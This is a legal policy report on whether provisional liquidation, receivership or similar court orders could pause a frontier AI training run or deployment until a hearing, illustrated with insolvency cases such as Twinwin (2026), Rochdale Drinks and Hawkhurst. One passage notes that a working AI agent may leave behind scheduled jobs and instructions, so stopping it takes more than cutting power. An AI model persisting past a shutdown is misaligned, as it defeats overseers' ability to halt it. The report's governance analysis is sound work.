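# Provisional liquidation as a way to pause an AI project until a court can hear the case

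## What provisional liquidation is, and what pausing an AI project would mean

Provisional liquidation is a temporary court order that puts an independent person in charge of a company's property. A judge can make the order after someone has asked the court to close the company for good, and it lasts until the court hears the case. The procedure is part of insolvency law in England and in many places that took their company law from England. Courts usually use it when a company's owners might empty its bank accounts before the hearing.

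A dispute over an artificial intelligence (AI) project can have the same timing problem. A regulator or private claimant may believe that a model under development is dangerous, but the developer can finish training it, deploy it or publish it before any judge has looked at the evidence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a survey of the powers that courts and agencies have to halt dangerous technology, found that these powers are mostly used after an incident. They are least suited to a catastrophe that unfolds faster than a court can sit. Could provisional liquidation, or an order modelled on it, pause an AI project long enough for a court to hear the case? Would the pause be workable, fair to the developer and reversible if the applicant turned out to be wrong?

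### How a winding-up works

Winding up a company means closing it, selling what it owns and distributing the proceeds, first to its creditors, the people it owes money. A winding-up petition is a request for a court to do this. According to the British government's guide *Wind up a company that owes you money*, an ordinary creditor must be owed at least £750 and be able to prove that the company cannot pay. A court may also wind up a company if it considers this "just and equitable", and the Secretary of State, a government minister, can petition in the public interest. Only these last two routes are likely to matter for a developer that pays its bills.

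Weeks pass between a petition and its hearing because other people have a right to know about the petition. Under *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016*, a creditor who petitions must normally publish a notice in the Gazette, the official public record, at least seven business days after the company receives the petition and at least seven business days before the hearing. Before publication, the company can pay, settle or go to court to stop the petition. Most petitions that do not go ahead end during this period, according to the law firm Summit Law LLP in *The Winding-Up Petition Procedure*. After publication, other creditors can come forward to support or oppose the petition. Together the two intervals take nearly three weeks, but the commercial advice site Company Debt, in *What is a Winding up Petition?*, puts the actual wait at eight to ten weeks.

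The directors still run the company while the petition is pending. If the court does wind the company up, payments made after the petition are void unless a judge approves them, but a creditor may be unable to recover money that has already left the country. Lawyers call this danger dissipation, which means moving, hiding, spending or destroying assets so that a later judgment can't be enforced against them.

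### Section 135

Under section 135 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a court in England and Wales may appoint a provisional liquidator at any time after someone presents a winding-up petition and before the court makes a winding-up order. It may choose the official receiver, a public official who handles insolvencies (and is not a receiver in the American sense), or "any other fit person". The section does not list the provisional liquidator's powers. The court decides which functions to confer, and its order may limit the liquidator's powers.

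In practice, a provisional liquidator's powers depend on the court's order. The Insolvency Service, the agency official receivers belong to, described the usual terms in *Content of Order, Duties and Functions of Provisional Liquidator* (2011), part of a staff manual it has since replaced. The provisional liquidator protects the assets, safeguards the records, and investigates only as far as necessary to find and recover property. A standard order lets them enter the premises, operate the bank accounts, redirect email, close websites, keep or dismiss employees, complete or terminate contracts, and hire specialists.

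Provisional liquidators normally cannot sell the company's assets. An official receiver who interferes in the company's affairs beyond the terms of the order may face a claim for damages. Wedlake Bell's *Aerovias del Continente Americano SA Avianca ors v Versilia Solutions Ltd* describes how provisional liquidators who had sold the company asked the court to ratify the sale, so that nobody could later challenge it as beyond their powers.

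The directors lose their authority to manage but can still instruct lawyers to oppose the petition. The company can also ask the court to end the appointment, under the *Provisional liquidator* chapter of the 2016 rules. Otherwise the appointment ends when the court dismisses the petition or makes a winding-up order.

A provisional liquidator other than the official receiver must be a qualified insolvency practitioner, according to the same Insolvency Service manual. In an AI case, a court therefore could not put a machine-learning engineer in charge of a data centre. It would have to appoint a practitioner, who would then hire the engineer.

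### Going to court without telling the company

A director who learns of the application in advance can move the company's money before the court makes an order. English courts therefore accept without-notice (or ex parte) applications, which a judge hears before the other side knows of them. In 2026, a judge appointed a provisional liquidator to Twinwin Limited this way within a day. According to the Insolvency Service, petitioners apply without notice when assets may disappear or when members of the public are suffering badly enough to need urgent action. If the court makes the order, the service's staff try to preserve the surprise. Its guidance in *Action Following Appointment of Official Receiver as Provisional Liquidator* was to send a team to each of the company's addresses and have all the teams enter at the same time.

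A hearing with one side missing is an obvious source of error, and the law puts several duties and safeguards around it:

- Full and frank disclosure is the applicant's duty to tell the judge everything material, including whatever helps the absent company. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that a court may set the appointment aside for a serious breach, though it can also let the order continue on new terms or penalise the applicant in costs.
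- An undertaking in damages is the applicant's promise to the court to pay for losses that the order causes if it proves to have been wrongly obtained. How much that promise is worth became a live issue in the Seahawk China Dynamic Fund litigation of 2022–2023.
- The return date is an early hearing at which the company can ask the judge to change or end the order.

Petitioners can also give the company notice of the application, and sometimes get what they want without the court appointing a provisional liquidator. The Insolvency Service observed that a company given notice will usually respond, and may promise the court that it will change its business practices. An AI developer facing such an application might offer to pause on terms it helped to write.

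### Other orders that hold things in place

A freezing injunction is milder because it forbids a company to move its assets but leaves the company in charge of its business. British insolvency law also provides for administrators, who run a company in financial difficulty to rescue it or to get its creditors more than immediate closure would.

American law has no general office of provisional liquidator. The nearest equivalent is a receiver, a person whom a court appoints to hold or manage property during a dispute. Williams, Nach and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Bankruptcy Isn't the Answer*, describe the receiver as the court's agent, who can sell property only if a statute or the court's order allows it. They list fraud and mismanagement among the grounds for appointing one. In 2025 the US District Court for the District of South Dakota appointed a receiver over two investment entities,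 Benaiah Capital and Benaiah Digital, after it found evidence of potential fraud and an imminent danger that more assets would be dissipated. This reasoning would be familiar to an English judge. Bloomberg Law's *Receiverships* (2021) explains that the federal securities regulator also often asks for a receiver when it thinks a company may waste its assets.

| Person or order | Who controls the business | What is protected | How it ends |
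|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional liquidator | The provisional liquidator; directors can still contest the petition | The company's assets and records until the petition hearing | Winding-up order, dismissal of the petition, or an earlier court order |
| Freezing injunction | The existing directors | Assets, usually up to the value of the claim | Final judgment or settlement, or an earlier court order |
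| Receiver (US) | The receiver, to the extent of the court's order | Property in dispute or at risk | The court discharges the receiver |
| Administrator | The administrator | The business as a going concern, or its value to creditors | After one year unless extended, or sooner if the administrator's work is done |

The column on control matters most for an AI pause. An injunction depends on the people it restrains obeying it, and Perez gives an example of how this can fail. An American court ordered Apple to let app developers link to payment pages outside its store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, and added a warning screen that the judge found was designed to put users off. The court held Apple in contempt. A custodian removes the opportunity to evade an order in this way by taking control of the business, but also displaces the managers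 who know how it works.

### What there is to pause

An AI developer makes a model in a training run, a long computation in which many specialised chips process data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. During the run, engineers save checkpoints from which training can resume. Stopping just after a checkpoint therefore wastes almost no computation, but the developer loses time, pays for idle chips and may lose its lead over a rival.

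In this report, an interim freeze is any temporary order that stops a training run, a deployment or the internal use of a model until a fuller hearing. The likely target is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict such a model by emergency order.

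What a freeze can achieve depends on where the model is. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats training, access through a company's servers, and release of the weights as separate points of control. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the weights stay on those servers. The developer can switch the service off and on again, though the interruption harms everyone who relies on it. If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can download them, and no order against the developer will recover those copies.

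Deleting a model is hard to enforce even if it was never publicly released. Perez cites federal orders that required the photo company Everalbum and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to destroy models built from people's images. Both orders relied on the firm's sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that no copy remains.

Internal use is easier to overlook. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research suggesting that companies may keep their most advanced systems in-house for long periods to speed up their own research. An order that covered only public deployment would not stop that work. Stopping a working system can also take more than cutting the power, because an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may leave behind scheduled jobs and instructions it has already sent. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical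 plant in the right order. Under American workplace-safety law, a court that halts a dangerous operation may not shut out the workers needed to close it down safely. A custodian of an AI project would need the developer's engineers for the same reason.

For these reasons, an unfinished training run is the most promising thing to freeze. *The Closing Window* (2026) supports a similar view. It describes a regime in which governments ban training above a threshold of computing power but let people keep using existing models, on the premise that those models are not catastrophically dangerous. It argues that containing a dangerous model once it exists may be prohibitively difficult, and that not training it is far easier. The paper is about agreements between states and gives courts no new powers, but its reason for acting before training is finished also applies to a court-ordered pause.

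### Protecting assets and stopping an activity

Provisional liquidation is poorly suited to pausing an AI project in one basic respect, because it protects assets for creditors, whereas a pause would stop an activity that may harm outsiders. According to LexisNexis' *Provisional liquidator*, the main reason for an appointment is the risk that creditors will otherwise suffer loss. People who fear a dangerous model may have no financial claim on its developer.

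The difference would affect the custodian's daily decisions. To an insolvency practitioner, the weights are valuable property, and a finished model is probably worth more than a partly trained one. Unless the order forbade it, a practitioner with power to complete the company's contracts could justify letting the training run finish. Insolvency lawyers do tend to view AI companies in terms of what their assets are worth. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* describes a failed firm's internal messages and engineering records as a hidden source of value, because another developer might buy them to train its next model.

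A judge must also think it likely that the court will eventually grant the petition to wind the company up. An applicant who wanted a pause of a few weeks would therefore have to argue for closing the developer permanently.

However, English judges do also use provisional liquidation to stop conduct. Most applications come from the Secretary of State on public-interest grounds, according to the Insolvency Service, and official receivers usually take on the role because the public needs protection from a business that is still running. Norton Rose Fulbright cites *Re Treasure Traders* (2005), in which the court appointed a provisional liquidator both to secure the assets and to prevent further unlawful activity. But that company was running an illegal lottery and was almost certain to be wound up, and few AI developers would be in that position.

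A brief search found no published proposal to put a provisional liquidator or a receiver in charge of an AI developer. The closest is in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which calls for an explicit route to injunctions against training or running AI systems where this endangers the public. Such an injunction would leave the developer's management in place. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes that a holding company take control after events such as a serious security breach, but only for legal entities that AI systems run, not for the companies that build those systems. Under section 135, a judge could in principle combine the two ideas and appoint a custodian to keep the chips idle and the weights where they are, but only once somebody had petitioned to close the company.

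## Twinwin Limited (2026): an appointment made in a day, without notice

On Thursday 5 March 2026, two companies asked the High Court in London to appoint provisional liquidators to Twinwin Limited, a lender with two employees. The next day, Judge Burton, a specialist insolvency judge, heard them in private and made the order. Twinwin did not know about the hearing. The High Court's *London Bridging Limited (In Administration), Re* (2026) sets out the judge's reasons step by step, so it is a useful example of how the remedy works in practice.

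### Where the money should have gone

Twinwin had close links to Market Financial Solutions (MFS), a London firm that arranged short-term property loans and collapsed in February 2026. Paresh Raja founded and ran MFS. In one part of the business, investors put about £400 million into a vehicle called CLYL SV, which passed the money to London Bridging Limited, another company with Raja on its board. London Bridging was meant to lend the money to property owners and take a mortgage from each. Repayments were meant to go into a collections account, which London Bridging held on trust for CLYL, and from there to CLYL every day.

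| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | A bank blocks the collections account, so CLYL stops receiving money from it |
| 5 January 2026 | A borrower repays part of a loan, and £608,786 goes to Twinwin |
| 9 February | CLYL asks the court to put London Bridging into administration |
| 13 February | London Bridging asks for more time. The judge adjourns, but appoints receivers over the collections account and the loan records |
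| 19 February | Raja applies to put MFS into administration under practitioners of his own choosing, and leaves for Dubai at about this time |
| 25 February | The court puts MFS into administration, under practitioners its creditors prefer |
| 27 February | A solicitor who acted for Twinwin tells the creditors' lawyers that he has never seen a key loan agreement |
| 2 March | London Bridging goes into administration |
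| 5–6 March | London Bridging and CLYL apply for provisional liquidators over Twinwin, file a winding-up petition and get their order |

The creditors found Twinwin partly by luck. On 24 February they finally obtained the title numbers of the mortgaged properties, and their lawyers lodged searches at the Land Registry, which records who owns each property and who has lent against it. Two days later a solicitor for someone buying one of the properties contacted them and put them in touch with the solicitor who had acted for Twinwin when three London properties were refinanced in July 2025.

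What looked like one loan turned out to have two agreements. In London Bridging's version, dated 25 July 2025, London Bridging lent £3,386,498 directly to the properties' owners at 0.7% a month. The solicitor had never seen this agreement, and the format of his firm's logo and the signature pages gave him "serious concerns". In the version he knew, dated a day earlier, Twinwin provided 95% of the money and the interest rate was 1.05% a month. An unidentified "introducing intermediary" also received £67,730.

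London Bridging's payment records fitted the second version. On 25 July it had sent £3,234,106 to Twinwin rather than to the owners. Twinwin then appears to have lent the money on at the higher rate. As far as the evidence showed, nobody had told London Bridging that Twinwin was involved. On a loan of £3.4 million, the difference between the two rates comes to nearly £12,000 a month.

### The test, step by step

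Judge Burton first had to decide whether the applicants could bring the case. They had no unpaid invoice and no earlier judgment against Twinwin. They said they were creditors because Twinwin owed them compensation for knowing receipt (taking trust money while aware that it is being paid out in breach of trust) and for dishonestly helping London Bridging and Raja to break their duties. The judge required a "good arguable case" for these claims, which is a lower standard than showing that they would probably succeed at trial.

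Even at that standard, the applicants had to show that Twinwin knew about the trust, and they relied on Raja's knowledge. His signature appeared to be on the trust deed, and the applicants told the judge during the hearing that it matched examples at Companies House, the company register. But Raja was not a director of Twinwin, whose only registered director and shareholder was Khemanand Hurhangee, an accountant who was also a director of at least 103 other companies. The applicants linked Raja to Twinwin through its former solicitor, who had told their lawyers that he took his instructions from Raja and an associate, and that in practice there was little distinction between Twinwin and MFS.

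Judge Burton next considered whether the court was likely to wind Twinwin up. The petition relied only on the "just and equitable" ground and did not argue that Twinwin was unable to pay its debts. The judge noted that creditors rarely bring such petitions, which usually come from the Secretary of State, but a 1996 case involving the Bell Group had confirmed that they can. The judge thought the petition likely to succeed because Twinwin had already received about £600,000 that should have gone to London Bridging, and because its only known purpose seemed to be to frustrate the lending arrangements. The questions are harder when a company has an established trade, and the Court of Appeal considered them in Rochdale Drinks (2011).

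Even with these two conditions met, the judge had a wide discretion over whether to make an order, and described the appointment as a serious intrusion that courts should avoid if something else would have the same effect. The judge made the appointment because there was a serious risk that Twinwin's assets would be dissipated and no other suitable way to secure them immediately.

### What counted as evidence of dissipation

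The evidence was about money that belonged elsewhere going into Twinwin, and about how the people behind the company had behaved. The judge inferred from this what they might do next, but did not identify any transfer out of Twinwin or any plan to make one.

The payment of £608,786 was the strongest evidence because it was specific and recent, and Twinwin's former solicitors had confirmed where it went. London Bridging had also ignored a court order to hand over information about the loans, which counted heavily.

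The collections account was more ambiguous. Only £10,000 had come in since 26 February, although the portfolio held about 220 mortgages with terms of 12 to 18 months, and some borrowers should have been repaying. The applicants asked the court to infer that the money had gone elsewhere. A lawyer for Twinwin could have replied that the bank had blocked the account in December, which might be an innocent reason to send repayments somewhere else. But the account apparently kept receiving repayments until the end of January, which weakens this reply.

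Raja's departure for Dubai is the weakest evidence on its own. Judge Burton called it recent and seemingly unexpected, but said that air strikes on nearby Iran might make it hard for him to return. The departure mattered because it came within days of the order to produce information.

An AI developer that announces its training runs and answers its regulator's questions would give a judge very little evidence of this kind. The closest equivalent might be evidence that the developer had hidden a training run or defied an order to disclose one.

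### A milder order had already failed

The receivers appointed on 13 February had more limited powers. They controlled one bank account and the loan records, while London Bridging's directors kept control of the rest of the business. London Bridging had three days to supply information about the loans and until 20 February to file its evidence. It did neither, and the applicants gave evidence that it had not cooperated with the receivers "to any meaningful extent".

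Cooperation would not have solved the whole problem. The receivers held London Bridging's account, but borrowers were sending money to Twinwin, which the order did not cover.

The obvious alternative was a freezing injunction against Twinwin, which English courts can grant just as quickly and without notice, but Judge Burton did not discuss one. Later in March, courts in London and Dubai froze Raja's own assets up to £1.3 billion and banned him from travelling, according to MPA's *London and Dubai courts back asset restraint and travel ban*. He also had to disclose every asset worth more than £10,000 and could spend only £5,000 a week without the MFS administrators' consent, as City AM's *Owner of collapsed lender MFS hit with freezing order* reported.

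An injunction was probably not enough because it would have left Hurhangee in charge of Twinwin, and perhaps left Raja in control through him. It would also have done little to protect the next borrower's repayment. Someone trustworthy had to receive that money and work out whose it was.

### Why the applicants did not tell Twinwin

English judges are supposed to be reluctant to appoint provisional liquidators without notice. According to New Law Journal's *Insolvency* (2014), the principles from a tax case, Winnington Networks, are that the appointment is a most serious step and that only exceptional circumstances justify making it without telling the company. One accepted reason is that a warning would let the company defeat the purpose of the order.

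The applicants relied on that reason, but they could have reached Hurhangee. Nobody had been able to contact him for a time, but he had very recently contacted London Bridging's administrators himself. The applicants decided not to tell him about the hearing until they knew more about his role, because they feared that telling him would amount to tipping off and that the assets would then disappear. That decision was sensible if he answered to Raja, but he might have helped them if he was an accountant who had lent his name to a company he did not understand. They could not tell which he was, and the judge accepted that they should not take the risk.

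Urgency alone would not have justified hearing the application without notice. Nine days earlier, in *Amber Bridging Limited (In Administration) & Anor v Market Financial Solutions Limited* (2026), another High Court judge had put MFS into administration a day after creditors applied. Those creditors had told others about the hearing, and a group who said they were owed about £169 million sent two barristers to oppose the proposed administrators and ask for a few more days. The judge heard their arguments but refused, because the delay was very unlikely to change the result. A court can therefore act within a day and still hear both sides, provided that giving notice is not itself dangerous.

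Twinwin was absent from the hearing, so the court relied on the applicants' barrister to raise the points in the company's favour, as part of his duty of full and frank disclosure. Judge Burton thanked him for observing that duty diligently. The judgment does not set out which points he raised, so an outsider cannot check how well he put the company's side.

### The safeguards in the order

The provisional liquidators had only the powers listed in the order, which allowed them to investigate Twinwin's dealings and protect its creditors' interests. In the Versilia case, provisional liquidators had sought approval only after a sale. The judge said that others should ask the court before selling, according to Restructuring GlobalView's *UK court considers the scope of provisional liquidators powers to sell* (2026). He did not rule out later approval, but practitioners should not count on it.

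Twinwin also had a return date and "liberty to apply", meaning that it could come back to court about the order without starting a new case.

CLYL volunteered an undertaking in damages, and the judge asked what it could pay with. CLYL pointed to at least £50 million of loans from the same troubled portfolio, secured by properly registered mortgages. That sum looks ample for a company of Twinwin's size, but other parties had earlier claims on it, so the judge required their confirmation and a further witness statement. The order took effect while that evidence was still outstanding.

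The choice of custodian received less scrutiny. The London Gazette's *Appointment of Liquidators* (2026) names the two provisional liquidators as Paul Allen and David Hudson of the advisory firm FRP. CLYL had earlier proposed Hudson as one of the administrators of London Bridging, and he was one of the receivers appointed on 13 February. He already knew the loans, which saved time and money. But London Bridging was now claiming against Twinwin, and in the MFS case the judge had warned that courts are cautious about an office-holder who may be one side's nominee. Judge Burton wrote of the need for "independent insolvency practitioners" but did not discuss the overlap, and nobody was in court to object to it.

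### After the order

A search found no report of the outcome at the return date or of a winding-up order. Allen and Hudson were still in office on 23 March, when they signed their notice in the Gazette. Courcoulas (2026), in *Collapsed lender MFS said to have never registered £300 mil of mortgages*, reported that there were new filings on 18 June in the petition to liquidate Twinwin, so the petition was apparently still undecided nearly fifteen weeks after the order. Provisional liquidation can end sooner. *Oenofuture Limited* (2026), a government notice, records one that began on 5 February 2026 and ended in a winding-up order on 4 March. Colliander (2026), in *Skuggbankens kollaps blev guldgruva för jurister*, reported at least 20 active court cases in the wider MFS dispute in October.

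Twinwin's borrowers included a dementia care home, a provider of retirement housing and a company that supports children with special needs, according to a Times article that LEXLAW reprinted as *Bridging Loan borrowers sucked into the MFS Vortex* (2026). One borrower, a family doctor, found more than one lender registered against her properties and did not know whom to repay. Receivers acting for lenders were threatening to sell her home, and she was asking liquidators in the MFS group to intervene. Provisional liquidators can preserve Twinwin's own rights, but their appointment does not stop other lenders from enforcing theirs.

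### What the applicants proved, and what the judge inferred

Nobody cross-examined a witness on 6 March, so none of the findings has been proved as a trial would require. But some of the facts would be hard to dispute. London Bridging's records show the July payment to Twinwin, Twinwin's former solicitors confirmed the January payment, and London Bridging missed the court's deadlines.

Raja's control of Twinwin was an inference, based largely on what one solicitor had told the applicants' lawyers. The judge did not find that anyone had forged the loan agreement that the solicitor did not recognise. The risk that Twinwin's remaining assets would disappear was a prediction.

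Later reports add detail, mostly from the same side. Bloomberg Law's *UK's MFS Accused of Using Front to Defraud Barclays, Castlelake* (2026) describes filings in which it was "unclear what legitimate business (if any)" Twinwin had. Courcoulas reported that by June the liquidators were alleging that Hurhangee held his shares on trust for Raja and acted on Raja's instructions. If a court accepts the allegation, that would vindicate the decision not to warn him.

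In another MFS dispute, a judge discharged an interim freezing order after a fuller hearing. Littleton Chambers' *Jonathan Cohen KC successful in high profile investor fraud claim* (2026) reports that the judge discharged the order on 30 June and ruled for an investor who had received some of the disputed money in good faith, as repayment of her original investment.

Judge Burton said only that the arrangements "appear clearly" to amount to a diversion of funds. Five months later, Norman (2026) still quoted that remark in *Natwest banked company used by MFS founder to 'siphon off' cash*, alongside a spokesperson's statement that Raja "does not recognise" this account of Twinwin and denies all wrongdoing.

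## Rochdale Drinks (2011) and later cases: custodians over companies that are still trading

Twinwin had two employees and no established trade that the judge could identify, so there was little business for a custodian to damage. Courts take more care with a company that has customers, suppliers and a payroll. The leading English case is *HMRC v Rochdale Drinks Distributors* (2011), in which the tax authority, HMRC, asked the court to appoint a provisional liquidator over a drinks wholesaler it accused of fraud.

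### The fraud HMRC alleged

A British business adds value added tax (VAT) to its sales, deducts the VAT it has paid to its suppliers, and sends HMRC the difference. A fraudster can claim the deduction with invoices for purchases that never happened. Taxation's *Provisional liquidator restored* (2011) reports that Rochdale registered for VAT in July 2007 and claimed a repayment of £171,569 in its first return. HMRC investigated and concluded that the company existed to evade VAT.

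The fullest account of the case is Maitland Chambers' *Revenue & Customs Commissioners v Rochdale Drinks Distributors Ltd (2011)*. HMRC said Rochdale had claimed deductions on invoices from six suppliers, used the same invoices repeatedly and under-reported the tax on its own sales. HMRC called five of the suppliers "missing traders", companies that charge VAT and disappear without paying it to the tax authority.

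In February 2011 HMRC petitioned to wind Rochdale up as insolvent. The same day, the court appointed a provisional liquidator at HMRC's request, without notice to Rochdale. HMRC served a tax assessment of about £2.3 million the next day.

Rochdale went back to court, and a different judge, Floyd, ended the appointment. He accepted that HMRC had an arguable case of fraud and forgery, but thought that a tax tribunal should try it. English courts do not normally wind up a company over a debt that it disputes on substantial grounds. Rochdale admitted owing HMRC some money, but Floyd thought it had a larger claim against HMRC. He also thought the risk that Rochdale would dissipate its assets was too small to justify the appointment.

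### Why the Court of Appeal restored the custodian

In October 2011 the Court of Appeal unanimously reinstated the provisional liquidator. It held that a creditor must first show that the court is likely to grant the winding-up petition. The judges set this threshold because an appointment often ends a company's trading for good, but they decided that HMRC had met it.

Rochdale had a right to appeal to the tax tribunal, but that did not show that an appeal had any merit. *Revenue and Customs v Rochdale Drinks Distributors Ltd* explains that a company cannot defeat a petition with "a cloud of objections" and must explain the dispute in detail. HMRC had raised serious questions about the invoices, so Rochdale had to show a good arguable case that the purchases were genuine, and its evidence fell far short. It also owed at least £340,000 that it did not dispute, and it had not shown that HMRC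 owed it more.

This reasoning puts a heavy burden on the company. Rochdale had to answer a tax bill that HMRC had calculated itself, shortly after a provisional liquidator had taken charge of its records. But the burden does not look unfair on the facts, because a wholesaler that had really bought drinks from six suppliers should have been able to produce delivery notes or proof of payment.

The court also found that a threat to assets is not the only thing that can justify an appointment. Rochdale was losing money, had not kept the books that the law requires, and had never paid any VAT. HMRC, unlike a bank, had not chosen to lend it money, and had a good reason to want an early investigation. Lord Justice Lewison, one of the three judges, warned against equating the test with the one for a freezing injunction. Preserving a company's records can be an important reason to appoint a provisional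 liquidator, and in Rochdale's case he saw "almost irrefutable evidence of chaos".

### The absent company

*HMRC v Winnington Networks* (2014) shows a difficulty with the Rochdale test when the company isn't in court. Tax Journal's *Application by HMRC for appointment of provisional liquidators* reports that HMRC applied without notice against two companies, with more than £16 million of VAT at stake. A company can resist a petition by showing a good arguable case against the debt, but these companies had no chance to do so. The judge gave this as a particular reason to require exceptional circumstances, and said an appointment needed "most anxious consideration", as New Law Journal reported. The judge still appointed the provisional liquidators.

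The phrase describes how carefully a judge should think, but not how strong the evidence must be. A pending tax appeal does not protect a company from provisional liquidation. In the same year, Parkwell Investments, a trading company, argued that a court should not pre-empt its appeals by appointing a provisional liquidator. Maitland Chambers' note on Parkwell records that the court still applied the Rochdale test and asked whether HMRC was likely to establish the debt.

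### Petitions in the public interest

HMRC was a creditor in all these cases, but the government can also ask a court to close a company that owes it nothing. Section 124A of the Insolvency Act lets the Secretary of State petition when an official investigation suggests that closing a company is "expedient in the public interest". The complaint is usually about how the company trades.

The court must then decide for itself whether winding the company up would be just and equitable. According to a summary of one such case in the property journal Estates Gazette, the judge weighs the reasons for and against closure and must identify which public interest closure would serve. The court can wind a company up even if it has not broken the law.

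In *Re Highfield Commodities* (1985), decided under an earlier statute, the company's barrister argued that a court could appoint a provisional liquidator over an unwilling company only if the company was obviously insolvent or its assets were in danger. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, disagreed, because the statute gave courts a general discretion and he saw nothing in it that confined them to those two situations. But he said that an appointment could have serious consequences for the company, and that the need for it "must overtop those consequences". On a public-interest petition, a court had to give the public interest its full weight.

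This case is the most useful English authority for anyone who wants to stop an activity. A government that feared a solvent AI developer's next model would not have to prove that the developer owed money or was about to hide any.

These cases can move quickly. In *Allso v Secretary Of State For Trade & Industry* (Evans-Lombe, 2004), the court appointed provisional liquidators to three companies on 3 November and wound the companies up on 17 December. A shareholder who said the companies were solvent appealed.

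### When something milder would do

As in the Twinwin case, a provisional liquidator is a last resort. Hodge (2013), in *Secretary of State for Business, Innovation and Skills v Hawkhurst Capital Plc*, applied this requirement to a company at the centre of a pension scheme. People moved their pension savings into Hawkhurst shares, which they could not sell until the end of 2026. In return, a company in the Seychelles lent them between 50% and 85% of what they had paid. Buyers had spent about €13.6 million on the shares, but the government's investigator doubted that the shares had any substantial value.

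The investigator wanted the trading to end immediately and had considered asking for an injunction. Judge Hodge accepted that one would probably fail, for these reasons:

- It would be hard to word. Hawkhurst did not openly sell its own shares, and the roles of the other companies in the scheme were unclear.
- It would be hard to enforce. Hawkhurst's only active director lived in Spain, and several of the other companies were overseas.
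- The judge did not trust the director to obey it. He had used an alias and refused to answer the investigators' questions.

Judge Hodge appointed the official receiver eight days after the government delivered its papers to Hawkhurst's registered office. Nobody appeared in court for the company. The judge described the government's evidence as a "prima facie case" for winding up, which sounds like a lower standard than Rochdale's, under which a creditor must show that a winding-up order is likely. But he also said there were good grounds for a winding-up order, so the result might have been the same under either test.

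Hawkhurst is good evidence that a provisional liquidator can stop harmful conduct that an injunction can't reach. But we can learn little from it about how much an appointment disrupts a working business, because the government's barrister told the judge that the company did not trade and only held investments.

Directors sometimes offer to change their behaviour instead. In Supporting Link, a 2004 case about a solvent company, the judge said courts should be slow to accept such promises on a public-interest petition unless the Secretary of State agrees, according to the case digest *Re Walter L Jacob Ltd*. This gives the government a good deal of control over whether a milder arrangement is available.

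Refusing to appoint a provisional liquidator can also harm the public. XXIV Old Buildings' *Public interest winding up petition* describes a company that made unwanted sales calls to sell a service for blocking such calls. The court refused to appoint a provisional liquidator, and the company carried on trading. More than two and a half years later, the petition was still some months away from a ten-day trial, and the directors had concluded that the company was insolvent. If the government's allegations were right, which no court had yet decided, the public went without protection for most of that time.

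The court can also hold the main hearing sooner. In a case against Combined Maintenance Services, reported in the barristers' magazine Counsel, the court waived the usual advertisement of the petition and brought the hearing forward. An earlier hearing avoids the need for a custodian when the facts are clear, but it would not have helped in a dispute that needed ten days of evidence.

### A custodian over solvent companies in Australia

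The most detailed recent judgment on solvent companies comes from Australia, where the rules are similar. Peter Krejci was the liquidator of several failed payroll companies, which had employed staff on behalf of other businesses. He alleged that the companies had paid the staff but diverted the money meant for income tax to connected companies. He had traced about A$5.3 million in transfers within the group that its commercial activities could not readily explain.

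On 19 February 2025 a judge appointed Krejci and a colleague, without notice, as provisional liquidators of three companies: CAP Accounting, Marginata and Reliance. The judge also made them receivers of a fourth, Accolade. Nine days later the companies asked another judge to remove them. In *Krejci (liquidator) v Panella, in the matter of Richmond Lifts Pty Ltd*, Cheeseman (2025) treated their application as the first hearing with both sides present, so Krejci had to justify the appointments afresh.

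#### Who controlled the companies

Krejci's case depended on showing that a businessman named Sam Cassaniti was running the companies as a shadow director, someone who runs a company without formally being on its board. The registered director of CAP Accounting could not recall ever hearing of the company. Marginata's director was Cassaniti's wife. She had given him the login to its bank account, and she said he negotiated its loans and told her about them afterwards. Reliance's director gave no evidence.

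Justice Cheeseman concluded that Cassaniti appeared to control all three companies. The finding was provisional, but Cassaniti later accepted that he had been a director of Marginata and Reliance in the wider legal sense.

The evidence that assets would disappear was less direct. The judge relied on the alleged dishonesty, the circulation of money between the companies and Cassaniti's failure to supply documents. During a search of the offices, a solicitor also recorded Cassaniti saying that other people did not have "the company where they hid all the money", and the judge gave this remark some weight.

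#### Why solvency did not save them

Krejci wanted the companies closed because of how they were run, and had not tried to prove that they were insolvent. The judge therefore assumed that they could pay their debts. Solvency normally counts against an appointment, but she held that it did not rule one out when there was good reason to distrust the management and the evidence pointed to serious, continuing breaches of company law. The companies' solicitor had focused on showing that they were solvent and had not explained the payments. The judge treated the missing explanation as a reason to keep the custodians in place.

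Justice Cheeseman was not satisfied that any milder measure would protect the creditors. At the end of the hearing, the companies' barrister suggested that independent directors might replace the provisional liquidators, but had no concrete proposal. The judge left open the possibility of a later application. A company that wants to avoid a custodian would do better to come to the hearing with the names of proposed directors and the terms of their appointment.

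#### The company that kept trading

Accolade was different because it had a working accounting business, with 19 staff and about 1,500 clients, that seemed separate from the alleged schemes. Krejci had asked only for receivers over its property. The receivers could investigate and protect that property without having to take over the business or stop it trading.

The receivers' appointment was also made under a different law, section 1323 of Australia's Corporations Act, which protects people to whom a company may owe money. Under that section the court carries out a "risk assessment", and the applicant does not have to show a prima facie case that the company is liable, or show that its assets are about to disappear. The milder order was therefore easier to justify than provisional liquidation, which required good prospects of a winding-up. Justice Cheeseman accepted that even receivers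 would probably interrupt Accolade's work and harm its reputation, but thought the creditors' need for protection mattered more.

#### A year later

Krejci was now in charge of companies that he was also suing. David Hudson had been in a similar position in the Twinwin case, but nobody was in court to object. Krejci's defendants objected, and in *Krejci (liquidator) v Panella (No 3)*, Justice Moore (2025) ordered that the custodians of Marginata, Reliance and Accolade be replaced. The judge accepted that this would cause delay and expense, but thought the conflict of interest was too basic to manage in any other way.

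The new provisional liquidators of Marginata and Reliance reported in December 2025 that a payroll scheme had probably operated. Their report supports Krejci's suspicions and carries more weight because the court appointed them on an application that Cassaniti himself had joined.

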